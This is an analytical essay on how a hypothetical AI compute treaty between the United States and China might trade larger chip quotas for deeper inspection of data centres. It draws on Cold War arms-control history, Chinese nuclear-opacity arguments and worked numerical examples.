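# Trading Inspection Depth Against Quota Size in AI Compute Treaties

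## Compute quotas, inspection and the bargain between them

A compute treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the computing power they devote to artificial intelligence (AI). No state has signed one. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and the calculations those chips perform. Developers also need data and algorithms, but Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is the easiest input to control because it is physical. Chips are made in factories, shipped as freight and housed in buildings that use a lot of power.

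Such a treaty would have to set how much compute each state may hold and how closely other states may inspect it. What a state will accept on one point depends on what it gets on the other, even though negotiators could settle them separately. A state that fears inspection might accept it in return for a larger allowance, and a state far ahead might give up part of its advantage to see more of its rival's chips. Some designs for this bargain make openness less harmful to the state that has most to fear from it, while others compensate that state for the harm.

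### What a ceiling would limit

A ceiling is the most compute a treaty lets a party hold or use. A limit on holdings caps the number of chips. Because chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, so a chip with twice that capacity counts as two. A limit on use caps the number of calculations, such as the total used to train one model, and an inspector can check it only by learning something about what the chips are doing.

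When Chinese firms rent chips in data centres outside China, a ceiling on chips within each state's borders would count those chips toward the host country's quota, while a ceiling on use could count them toward China's. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this access further, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ownership raises a related difficulty, because an American ceiling would in practice bind a handful of companies. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and Google alone holds about a quarter of the global total (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026).

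A quota is the share of permitted compute that the treaty allots to one party, and the lead is the ratio of the stronger party's compute to the weaker party's. Equal quotas would reduce the lead to one, while quotas proportional to present holdings would keep it at its current level.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A state that would have grown at that rate but froze its compute for a year would end the year with less than a third of the compute it could have had. Most of what a state gives up by accepting a ceiling is therefore future growth. A limit on the number of chips also doesn't limit what those chips can do. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of their deliberately pessimistic premises, that better algorithms may rapidly raise the capability available from a given amount of compute.

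### Why a limit needs checking

Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still race, because each fears being the only one to hold back. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Verification, which they define as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance, can overcome this problem. Their example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of deals that Washington and Moscow could realistically consider.

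Smuggling gives some idea of how much compute can move without outsiders seeing it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and Epoch AI calculates that at the top of it, smuggled chips would make up the majority of China's AI compute. Trade records have similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

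These figures measure outsiders' uncertainty. They are not evidence that Beijing would cheat on a treaty, since the smugglers were evading American law and a Chinese government that signed a treaty would be declaring its own holdings. But a treaty partner would start with the same uncertainty, with an upper estimate more than five times the lower one. The useful quantity for a negotiator is hidden compute, which is the amount a party could hold undeclared without detection at a given level of inspection, whether or not it does so.

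### Four inspection depths

Inspection depth is how much an inspector may see. It can be divided into four steps, each including the ones before it.

| Depth | What the inspector sees | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Satellites and open sources | Large buildings, power supply, trade records, company statements | The contents of any building; small or disguised sites |
| 1. Declared sites and totals | The state's own list of data centres and chips | Undeclared sites; false totals at declared ones |
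| 2. Chips counted on site | The chips themselves and their serial numbers | Chips at undeclared sites that no record reveals as missing |
| 3. Workloads monitored | What the counted chips are running | Work on chips that never entered the count |

Depth 0 methods, which Harack and colleagues call unilateral, need nobody's permission. Harack and colleagues consider them good enough to give a broad picture of a rival's investment in compute and power. Estimates for a single large site can be quite precise. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. National totals are harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only part of the country's systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

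From depth 1 onward the inspected state has to cooperate. It declares its chips, sites or uses, and other states compare the declaration with what they can see from outside. This adds less physical evidence than one might expect. Its main value is that an undeclared data centre becomes a violation as soon as anyone finds it, whereas without a declaration it would only be an unexplained building.

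At depth 2, inspectors enter the halls and count the chips, which can also reveal that some are being kept elsewhere. If a manufacturer's records show 100,000 chips delivered to a country and inspectors find 80,000, the host has to account for the other 20,000. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a small set of records would cover most of them. Those records would be least reliable for smuggled chips, whose paperwork is false, and for chips from Chinese factories, where the inspected state also keeps the records. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to check small sites as well as large ones.

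Depth 3, the monitoring of workloads, is mostly not yet possible. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would require narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run tests without revealing private information.

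### What openness costs, and to whom

Information that proves compliance can also hurt the state that supplies it. A list of data centres could serve as a list of targets. A count of chips by type exposes a state's suppliers and shortages, and a record of workloads may contain commercial or military secrets. This is the transparency-security trade-off, which Harack and colleagues call the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman base their theory of why arms control is rare on this trade-off.

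The trade-off can burden one party more than the other. The transparency-cost gap is the difference between the burdens that the same inspection places on each party.

In a hypothetical example, State A holds 10 million H100-equivalents and State B holds 2 million, so A's lead is 5 to 1. These sizes are realistic in scale, since Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, though at recent growth rates that total goes out of date within months. The treaty sets each state's quota at its present holdings and allows inspection at depth 1, where each side declares its sites and totals. A now proposes moving to depth 2, where inspectors count chips on site. For simplicity, the figures leave out any compute A might hide.

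| Millions of H100-equivalents | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's declared compute | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B's possible hidden compute | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The most B could really hold | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Lead that A can rely on | 3.3 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

The deeper inspection benefits A considerably. At depth 1, A must allow for a rival 50% larger than declared, but at depth 2 it need only allow for one 10% larger.

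For B, the same step of opening its halls to inspectors is as unwelcome as losing 0.6 million chips of quota, so its government would be equally content with 1.4 million at depth 1 and its full 2 million at depth 2. The equivalent loss for A is 0.1 million, which makes the transparency-cost gap 0.5 million. The contrast is sharper as a share of each state's holdings, at 30% for B and 1% for A. The subtraction also assumes that a chip is worth the same to both states, which is doubtful when A owns five times as many as B, so the gap is only a convenient measure.

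B has an obvious reason to refuse, and A has two ways to respond. It can help to narrow the gap, by lowering what inspection costs B. Suppose the two agree on managed access, meaning inspection under rules that let the host shield information unrelated to compliance, and suppose the rules halve B's cost to 0.3 million. The gap falls to 0.2 million. (Making inspection more painful for A would shrink the gap too, but it would make agreement harder, so it does not count as narrowing here.)

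Alternatively, A can compensate B for the gap. An extra 0.5 million of quota would reduce B's net loss to 0.1 million, the same as A's. The compensation doesn't change what the inspectors see, and B still loses 0.6 million to inspection, so the gap is still 0.5 million. A could equally compensate B by cutting its own compute, which would reduce A's lead. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* explores this kind of exchange.

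Governments can trade a larger quota for deeper inspection now because they need only agree on a number. Narrowing what inspectors learn depends on methods that protect secrets, and a badly designed method may also keep inspectors from finding hidden chips. The weakness of offering quota is that B cannot take back what inspectors have learned if A withdraws the quota in a later dispute. With narrower inspections, B will have revealed less if the treaty collapses.

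### How much compute the United States and China hold

In the real world, A is the United States and B is China, and the US lead is wider than A's lead in the example. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The analyst Dan Wang gives roughly the same ratio in *America and China*, a November essay in Freedom Frequency, and Parrack (2026) puts it at 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* An older Epoch AI count, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15%, or 5 to 1. That count measured clusters, while the newer estimate traces chips, so the two alone do not establish a trend.

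Chinese figures differ widely from Epoch AI's. In *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, Li (2026) reported figures from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that give the United States 46% of global computing capacity and China 21%. These figures cover all computing, not just AI chips, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Negotiators would have reason to contest the definition. If the two states divided a joint ceiling of 12 million H100-equivalents in proportion to their shares, China would receive about 1.5 million on Epoch AI's figures and about 3.8 million on Wu's. That gap of 2.3 million is nearly three times the 0.8 million of hidden compute that deeper inspection removes in the example.

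Forecasts also differ. Wu expects China's share to reach 30% by 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China's government has reason to resist freezing the present ratio if it believes Wu's forecast, but it might welcome a freeze if it believes Epoch AI's, since the ratio would otherwise move further against it.

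### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had published anything indicating that a compute limit was under negotiation. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two heads of state agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments have agreed on little else about AI.

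The dialogue gained a name and a channel for reporting incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) carried matching statements from both governments and reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give the other.

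American officials said openly that they wanted little from the talks. Before the summit, Trump said of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and added that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Afterwards Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). An international inspectorate for data centres would presumably count as global governance.

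The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese version, given by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails", but the leaders did not discuss what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The military pledge falls in an area that Harack and colleagues consider among the hardest to verify. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, but expect rules for data centres to become verifiable in that time.

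The United States limits China's compute unilaterally through export controls, and offers no quota or inspection rights in return. It tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as their unfinished business.

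## What inspection costs the stronger and the weaker side

In the example of States A and B, opening data centres to inspectors harms the weaker state six times as much as the stronger one. There are good arguments for that assumption and for its opposite. Inspection may harm the weaker state more because it reveals how far behind that state is and where an enemy could hurt it. It may harm the stronger state more because that state owns the algorithms and models that a rival would most like to copy. Which argument holds depends on the kind of information inspectors see, which varies with the depth of inspection.

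### Soviet secrecy

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a scheme that would let the United States and the Soviet Union freely survey each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected it. His son, Sergei Khrushchev (1999), wrote that his father had no objection to the idea itself but feared that American crews would discover how much weaker the Soviet Union was, and that this might prompt a preventive attack. The elder Khrushchev opposed later inspection proposals for the same reason.

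The Soviet fear of the flights was reasonable. According to *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the United States already had the weapons in 1955 for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces. It mainly lacked accurate targeting data, which the flights would have supplied. Soviet negotiators argued for decades that inspection without disarmament was espionage, and SIPRI partly agrees. The same photograph can help one government agency confirm compliance and another aim missiles.

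Secrecy also let the Soviet Union exaggerate its strength. By Sergei Khrushchev's figures, it had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956 and the American advantage was 10.8 to 1. That April his father told his British hosts that he had plenty of warheads and the missiles to deliver them, though Soviet factories were then building only one type of ballistic missile. The CIA analyst Halpern also concluded, in *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament*, that Moscow had for a time misled the world about its strategic power. A state in this position loses influence when inspectors publish the true size of its arsenal, even if nobody attacks it.

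*The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) quotes the historian John Newhouse, who thought the Soviet aversion to inspection was genuine but came partly from how little Moscow would gain from direct access to the United States, where not much was concealed. Identical inspection rights would therefore have been an unequal exchange. The two governments left on-site inspection out of their 1972 agreements on strategic weapons and relied on what the texts call "national technical means", such as satellites, which would be depth 0 in a compute treaty.

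A government's stated objections are still a poor measure of how much inspection would harm it. SIPRI describes both governments making proposals they expected the other to refuse. By the mid-1980s Moscow accepted satellite reconnaissance and considered itself the military equal of the United States, yet a Soviet military journal still described Western transparency proposals as "legitimized espionage". Fear of exposing weakness therefore can't fully explain Soviet suspicion.

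### Chinese arguments for opacity

Chinese writers on arms control have made the weaker side's case more systematically. Wu Riqiang, in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, reports a common view among Chinese scholars that transparency favours strong countries, which can use it to put pressure on weak ones, and makes weak countries more vulnerable. The United States has such a large arsenal that it could publish its exact number of warheads without weakening its deterrent, but China would endanger its small arsenal if it disclosed how many weapons it had and where they were.

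In May 2010, the United States disclosed a stockpile of 5,113 nuclear warheads, down 84% from 1967. *Transparency Conceals Fear* (Teng, 2010) reports that many analysts saw this as an attempt to pressure China into disclosing its own.

The military logic rests on what Wu, in a separate article, calls "first strike uncertainty", in which China deters an attack by keeping the attacker unsure that it can destroy all its missiles. Suppose an attacker has found 20 missiles. If it knows there are only 20, it can plan to destroy them all. If there might be 25, it has to expect retaliation from as many as five, and that uncertainty protects China whether or not the extra five exist.

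On this account, opacity is a substitute for strength, and a state should need less of it as its forces improve. The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014) predicted this. Li Bin, a Chinese arms-control scholar whom Wu cites, more specifically expected China to rely in future on hiding where its weapons were, and less on hiding how many it had.

Beijing Review (2012) gave a different defence, arguing that China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first makes the number and location of its weapons unimportant. Western scholars reply, in Wu's summary, that intentions can change much faster than forces. The Chinese argument would not work under a compute ceiling, because a ceiling limits the amount of compute.

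Opacity also has drawbacks. Wu notes that some foreign scholars wrongly believe China has far more warheads than the usual estimates, and so oppose cuts to their own countries' arsenals.

The argument applies only partly to compute. China's ability to retaliate doesn't depend on its data centres surviving an attack, so exposing them is less dangerous than exposing missiles. Large data centres also can't move. Li expected China to disclose numbers and hide locations, but outsiders can easily locate a data centre and have difficulty counting the chips inside.

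### What outsiders do not know about Chinese compute

The most detailed public attempt to count the chips is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up four sources of supply.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
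| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 7.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The smuggling figure is sensitive to individual reports. News of one alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro raised the median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on demand for computing, also arrived at about 2.8 million but describes that method as less precise, so the match is weaker confirmation than it appears.

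Inspectors in Chinese data centres would see only three of the four categories, about 1.8 million of the 2.8 million. The fourth category is rented chips, which are in other countries, and the cloud companies that rent them out hold the records. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. American companies therefore keep confidential part of the information that Washington lacks about Chinese compute.

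Inspection could also reveal what Chinese factories can make, since current estimates seem to conflict badly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of dies (bare pieces of silicon) a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's output can still be right, because a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the bottleneck. The quality of the finished chips is also unknown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who found that Huawei's best chip performs 60% as well as an H100.

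A count of chips on site would answer much of this, because each finished chip shows that China had the memory to complete it. Inspectors could learn more from serial numbers. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If numbering starts at 1 and inspectors record a random sample of *k* chips, of which the highest number is *m*, the standard estimate of total production is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. With 100 chips and a highest number of 700,000, that gives about 707,000. A manufacturer can defeat the method by numbering its chips at random. If it did not, Washington would learn how well its controls on memory were working and where to tighten them.

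### Why the stronger side may pay more

During the Cold War, a US senator suggested that Americans would probably not want communists "running around our defense plants". William Colby, a former head of the CIA, answered that Lockheed might not like Soviet colonels walking through its "skunk works", the division that designs its secret aircraft. SIPRI uses the exchange to question how the United States would have reacted if Moscow had accepted US demands for inspection.

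A frontier developer's data centre is the AI equivalent of the skunk works. It holds the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The code and technical records around the chips may also reveal how the developer trains its models, and Harack and colleagues describe algorithms as potentially extremely sensitive.

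Unlike a leaked chip count, leaked methods would make the rival stronger. Suppose State A has 10 million H100-equivalents, State B has 2 million, and A's methods get three times as much out of each chip. A's chips then do the work of 30 million, which makes its effective lead 15 to 1. If inspectors learn the methods and B adopts them, B's 2 million chips do the work of 6 million and the lead falls to 5 to 1. B has gained the equivalent of 4 million chips while staying within its quota. A would gain little from a leak in the other direction, since its methods are already better.

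Inspection could expose secrets on both sides, because Chinese developers have efficient methods that American companies would like to see. But Chinese developers have published the weights of some of their leading models, such as DeepSeek-R1, so an inspector who copied those weights would gain nothing.

American suspicion on this point is already strong. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Chinese researchers consider access to AI systems necessary for assessing their safety, and that officials in Washington can easily hear this as pressure to share sensitive technology. It also describes American concern about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. A request to monitor workloads would presumably raise more suspicion than a request for safety testing.

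*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict treaty under which inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, to check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. The paper lists leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks, but accepts both because it argues that the alternative could end in human extinction. Companies that want to preserve that lead, as Anthropic does, would give more weight to the leaks.

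Inspection could also expose private companies' secrets. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because effective inspectors would have had to collect information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. In AI, even basic totals for single companies are confidential. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates Google DeepMind's compute at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and other uses. It is half as wide as ChinaTalk's range for the whole of China. Google would want to keep the figure from competitors such as OpenAI at least as much as from the Chinese government.

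### What the rival already knows

Harack and colleagues argue that how much openness harms a state's security depends on how sensitive the information is, how much an inspection reveals beyond what it needs to, and what the other side could find out anyway. An inspection harms security only if it reveals something the rival didn't already know, so it does no harm if the rival's intelligence services have already discovered everything the inspection would accidentally expose.

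Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 170 megawatts. Declaring the address would reveal nothing new, and declaring the chip count would only correct an estimate. Declaring Huawei's plans could reveal more, since a report that the campus may grow to 50 buildings remains unconfirmed. Outsiders know little about Chinese plans in general. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of AI clusters planned through 2030 for lack of information.

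Horinger is also an unusually visible site, and it holds under 5% of the compute that ChinaTalk places inside China. The same duty to declare can therefore reveal much more about one side than the other. Suppose every data centre in the example holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, so B has 20 centres and A has 100. A's analysts have found 12 of B's centres, while B's analysts have found 95 of A's, because American companies announce most of theirs.

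| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 100 | 20 |
| Already known to the rival | 95 | 12 |
| Newly revealed by a declaration | 5 | 8 |
| Newly revealed share of compute | 5% | 40% |

If A's satellites later find six more of B's sites, a declaration by B would reveal the location of only 10% of its compute. The gap between what the two sides lose by disclosing locations would then narrow, even though B had received no payment or new protection.

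This argument is hard to use in negotiations because B doesn't know which 12 sites A has found. A could tell B, but Perry describes how governments hesitate to reveal what they know because doing so can compromise the methods they used to learn it. B may therefore treat all 20 locations as secrets and demand compensation for all 20. A may also already have a rough estimate of what B fears it will discover but be unwilling to bomb or impose sanctions on that basis, and an inspection can make A certain enough to act.

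### Five kinds of cost

The table divides the information that inspection exposes into five kinds. The last column relies on public estimates, and intelligence services presumably know more.

| Information | First exposed at | Who bears more | What the rival probably knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Depth 1 | Weaker side | Most large sites; few small or military ones |
| Capacity | Depth 1, confirmed at depth 2 | Weaker side | China's total to within a factor of about three |
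| Supply routes | Depth 2 | Weaker side, by a wide margin | Legal purchases; some smuggling channels |
| Technical secrets | Mostly depth 3 | Stronger side | Published methods; little about unreleased models |
| Commercial data | Company totals at depth 1, customers at depth 3 | Stronger side | Rough company totals; few customer details |

Location is the least one-sided of the first three. Harack and colleagues expect any military that depends on AI chips, including the American military, to resist revealing where all its chips are. Even in peacetime, the information could help someone plan a cyberattack. They think disclosure matters much less for ordinary businesses, so a treaty could ask for the precise locations of commercial sites and make other arrangements for military ones.

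Like Khrushchev, the weaker side has reason to keep its capacity secret, because a low figure would expose its weakness. For China, a low figure would also show the United States that export controls are working. China may still be willing to state a total while refusing to let anyone check it. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 delivers about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so if officials counted that way, the total is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China.

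Inspection burdens the two sides most unevenly when it exposes supply routes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. More than half of the chips in its median estimate of the total have left no public trail. Some routes can be traced through open records. C4ADS (2026), a research group, used Chinese government documents to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought through uncredentialed companies. Inspection could reveal more, because an inspector who reads the serial number on a smuggled chip can ask Nvidia who first bought it, and American prosecutors can trace its route from that buyer. By admitting inspectors, China would be helping to shut down its own supply. The United States has no comparable exposure because its companies buy their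 chips openly. Managed access rules could forbid inspectors to pass serial numbers to prosecutors, but this would help only if China believed that the inspectors would obey.

Inspection reveals little about technical secrets or customer data until depth 3, when inspectors monitor workloads and therefore need to know what the chips are running. Counting chips doesn't require that knowledge, although someone must enter the building, which creates some opportunity for spying. Depth 3 would expose sensitive information in China too, since its military and security services also use AI, but the stronger side has more worth copying.

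### How the gap changes sign

The example assigns each side a burden at each step, in millions of H100-equivalents of quota, to show how the burden moves from one side to the other. The figures are invented, except that the step to depth 2 keeps its earlier values of 0.6 million for B and 0.1 million for A. For the last step, A's 1.2 million assumes a 30% chance that its training methods leak, and counts B's gain of 4 million from a leak as A's loss.

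| Step | Cost to B | Cost to A | B's total cost minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| To depth 1: declare sites and totals | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| To depth 2: count chips on site | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| To depth 3: monitor workloads | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

By depth 2 the weaker state (B) has paid 0.7 million more than the stronger state (A), but by depth 3 it has paid 0.3 million less. This reversal depends on how likely A thinks a leak is. If A put the chance below about 23%, B would have paid more in total at every depth. The last step alone would still cost A more than B unless A put the chance below 5%.

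Suppose A compensates B with 0.7 million of extra quota for accepting depth 2, which leaves each side with a net cost of 0.2 million. If the treaty later moves to depth 3 with B's extra quota unchanged, B's net cost rises to 0.4 million and A's to 1.4 million, leaving A 1 million worse off than B. To equalise the costs again, B would have to give up the 0.7 million and another 0.3 million, after A had already learned its supply routes and chip counts.

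## A larger quota in return for deeper inspection

The simplest way to compensate a state for opening its data centres to inspectors is to let it hold more compute. A treaty could set a larger quota for each deeper level of inspection and let each party choose its level. A state that prizes secrecy could then choose shallower inspection and accept a smaller quota.

Governments that bargain over inspection alone have less to trade. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. But because a complete ban allows no tests, Washington could not offer to permit a few in return for more inspections. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal and included no on-site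 inspection. A compute ceiling would be well above zero, so negotiators could offer a larger quota in return for deeper inspection.

### The case for a menu

State A cares about State B's real total, declared and hidden together. Suppose A will accept a total of up to 3 million H100-equivalents. At depth 1, where B could hide 1 million, A cannot safely agree to a declared quota above 2 million. At depth 2, B could hide only 0.2 million, so A could raise the quota to 2.8 million and the worst-case total would still be 3 million. The chips B could hide reduce its quota even if it is honest and has hidden none. By accepting the deeper inspection, an honest B could run 0.8 million more H100-equivalents.

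A menu also helps when A doesn't know how much B values secrecy. If A asks, B has reason to exaggerate, since a higher answer should bring a higher offer. Economists call this use of a menu screening. Insurers, for example, charge less to drivers who agree to pay more of any claim themselves. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to take those terms, so insurers learn more from the choice than they would by asking.

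In the example, A could offer B either a quota of 2 million H100-equivalents at depth 1 or 2.65 million at depth 2. B's choice depends on how much it dislikes having its chips counted.

| What depth 2 costs B | Value to B of 2.0 at depth 1 | Value to B of 2.65 at depth 2, less that cost | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.35 | Depth 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.05 | Depth 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.75 | Depth 1 |

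As long as B doesn't expect a better offer after refusing the first, it has no reason to bluff, because choosing the wrong pair would leave it worse off. B's choice tells A whether inspection costs B more or less than 0.65 million. A menu with more steps would narrow the range, and there are plenty of measures to build the steps from. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements, and one of its sources lists up to a hundred policies.

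The same menu could apply to every state that joins. Negotiators would then not need a separate bargain with each government, and a state that could not tolerate inspectors in its data centres could still join with a smaller quota.

A has to give something up for what it learns, because a state that would have accepted 0.3 million receives 0.65 million. A may therefore be tempted to offer less. Suppose A thinks the three costs in the table are equally likely and values the inspection at 0.7 million. An offer of 0.65 million has a two-in-three chance of being accepted and would then gain A 0.05 million, for an average of about 0.03 million. If A offers 0.35 million instead, the chance falls to one in three, but the gain rises to 0.35 million and the average to about 0.12 million. A would do better on average with the lower offer, but a B whose cost was 0.6 million would reject it, even though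 both states could have gained from a deal.

### The range of possible prices

Moving to depth 2 removes 0.8 million of B's possible hidden compute, but A would lose 0.1 million because B's inspectors would enter A's data centres in return. A can therefore offer at most 0.7 million of extra quota. B needs at least 0.6 million to offset its own loss from inspection, so any amount from 0.6 to 0.7 million would leave neither state worse off.

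If B's quota rises by 0.65 million to 2.65 million in return for deeper inspection, the most B could really hold falls from 3 million to 2.85 million. The lead A can rely on grows slightly, from 3.3:1 to 3.5:1. But A's lead on declared figures shrinks from 5:1 to 3.8:1, and opponents of the treaty within A would presumably quote those figures.

The general condition is that quota can buy inspection only if inspection removes more possible hidden compute than it costs the two sides together. If *H*₁ is the compute B could hide before the change and *H*₂ the compute it could hide afterwards, and *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ are the costs of inspection to each side, then both sides can gain only if

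*H*₁ − *H*₂ > *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ.

In the example, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.7, so the deal has little room for error. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Original example | Hidden compute starts at 0.5 | Managed access halves B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden compute removed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Most A can offer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Least B will accept | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
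| Room for a deal | 0.1 | None (0.4 short) | 0.4 |

If hidden compute at depth 1 is 0.5 million, A learns too little from deeper inspection to justify the extra quota B would require. With the other figures unchanged, the exchange fails whenever hidden compute at depth 1 is below 0.9 million. A will therefore grant the most quota to inspect a rival it knows little about, and better satellites could remove its reason to grant any. They might also reduce the extra quota B requires, since inspectors would reveal less that was new. But with hidden compute at 0.5 million, B's requirement would have to fall to 0.2 million or less for the exchange to work.

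The last column shows why it helps to make inspection less harmful before offering extra quota in return for it. Managed access narrows the transparency-cost gap, which extra quota can't do, and here it also makes the range of quota increases that both governments would accept four times as wide.

Even the original margin may be too generous. The example assumes that B could hide 0.2 million at depth 2 regardless of its quota. If B could always hide an amount equal to 10% of what it declares, a larger quota would also let it hide more, and the most A could offer would fall to about 0.64 million.

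All of this assumes that A judges B by its worst-case total. B would certainly be entitled to the extra quota, but it might not hide any compute. If A went by averages, it would multiply the 0.8 million by its estimate of the chance that B hides as much as it can. The gain would then offset both sides' losses only if A put that chance at 87.5% or more, and a government that thought so would be unlikely to sign any treaty with B. Worst-case planning is common in defence ministries, and A may reasonably care more about a large secret stockpile than its probability suggests. A finance ministry might calculate differently, so a government in which both had a say could refuse a quota increase that its generals would accept.

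### What a state with something to hide would choose

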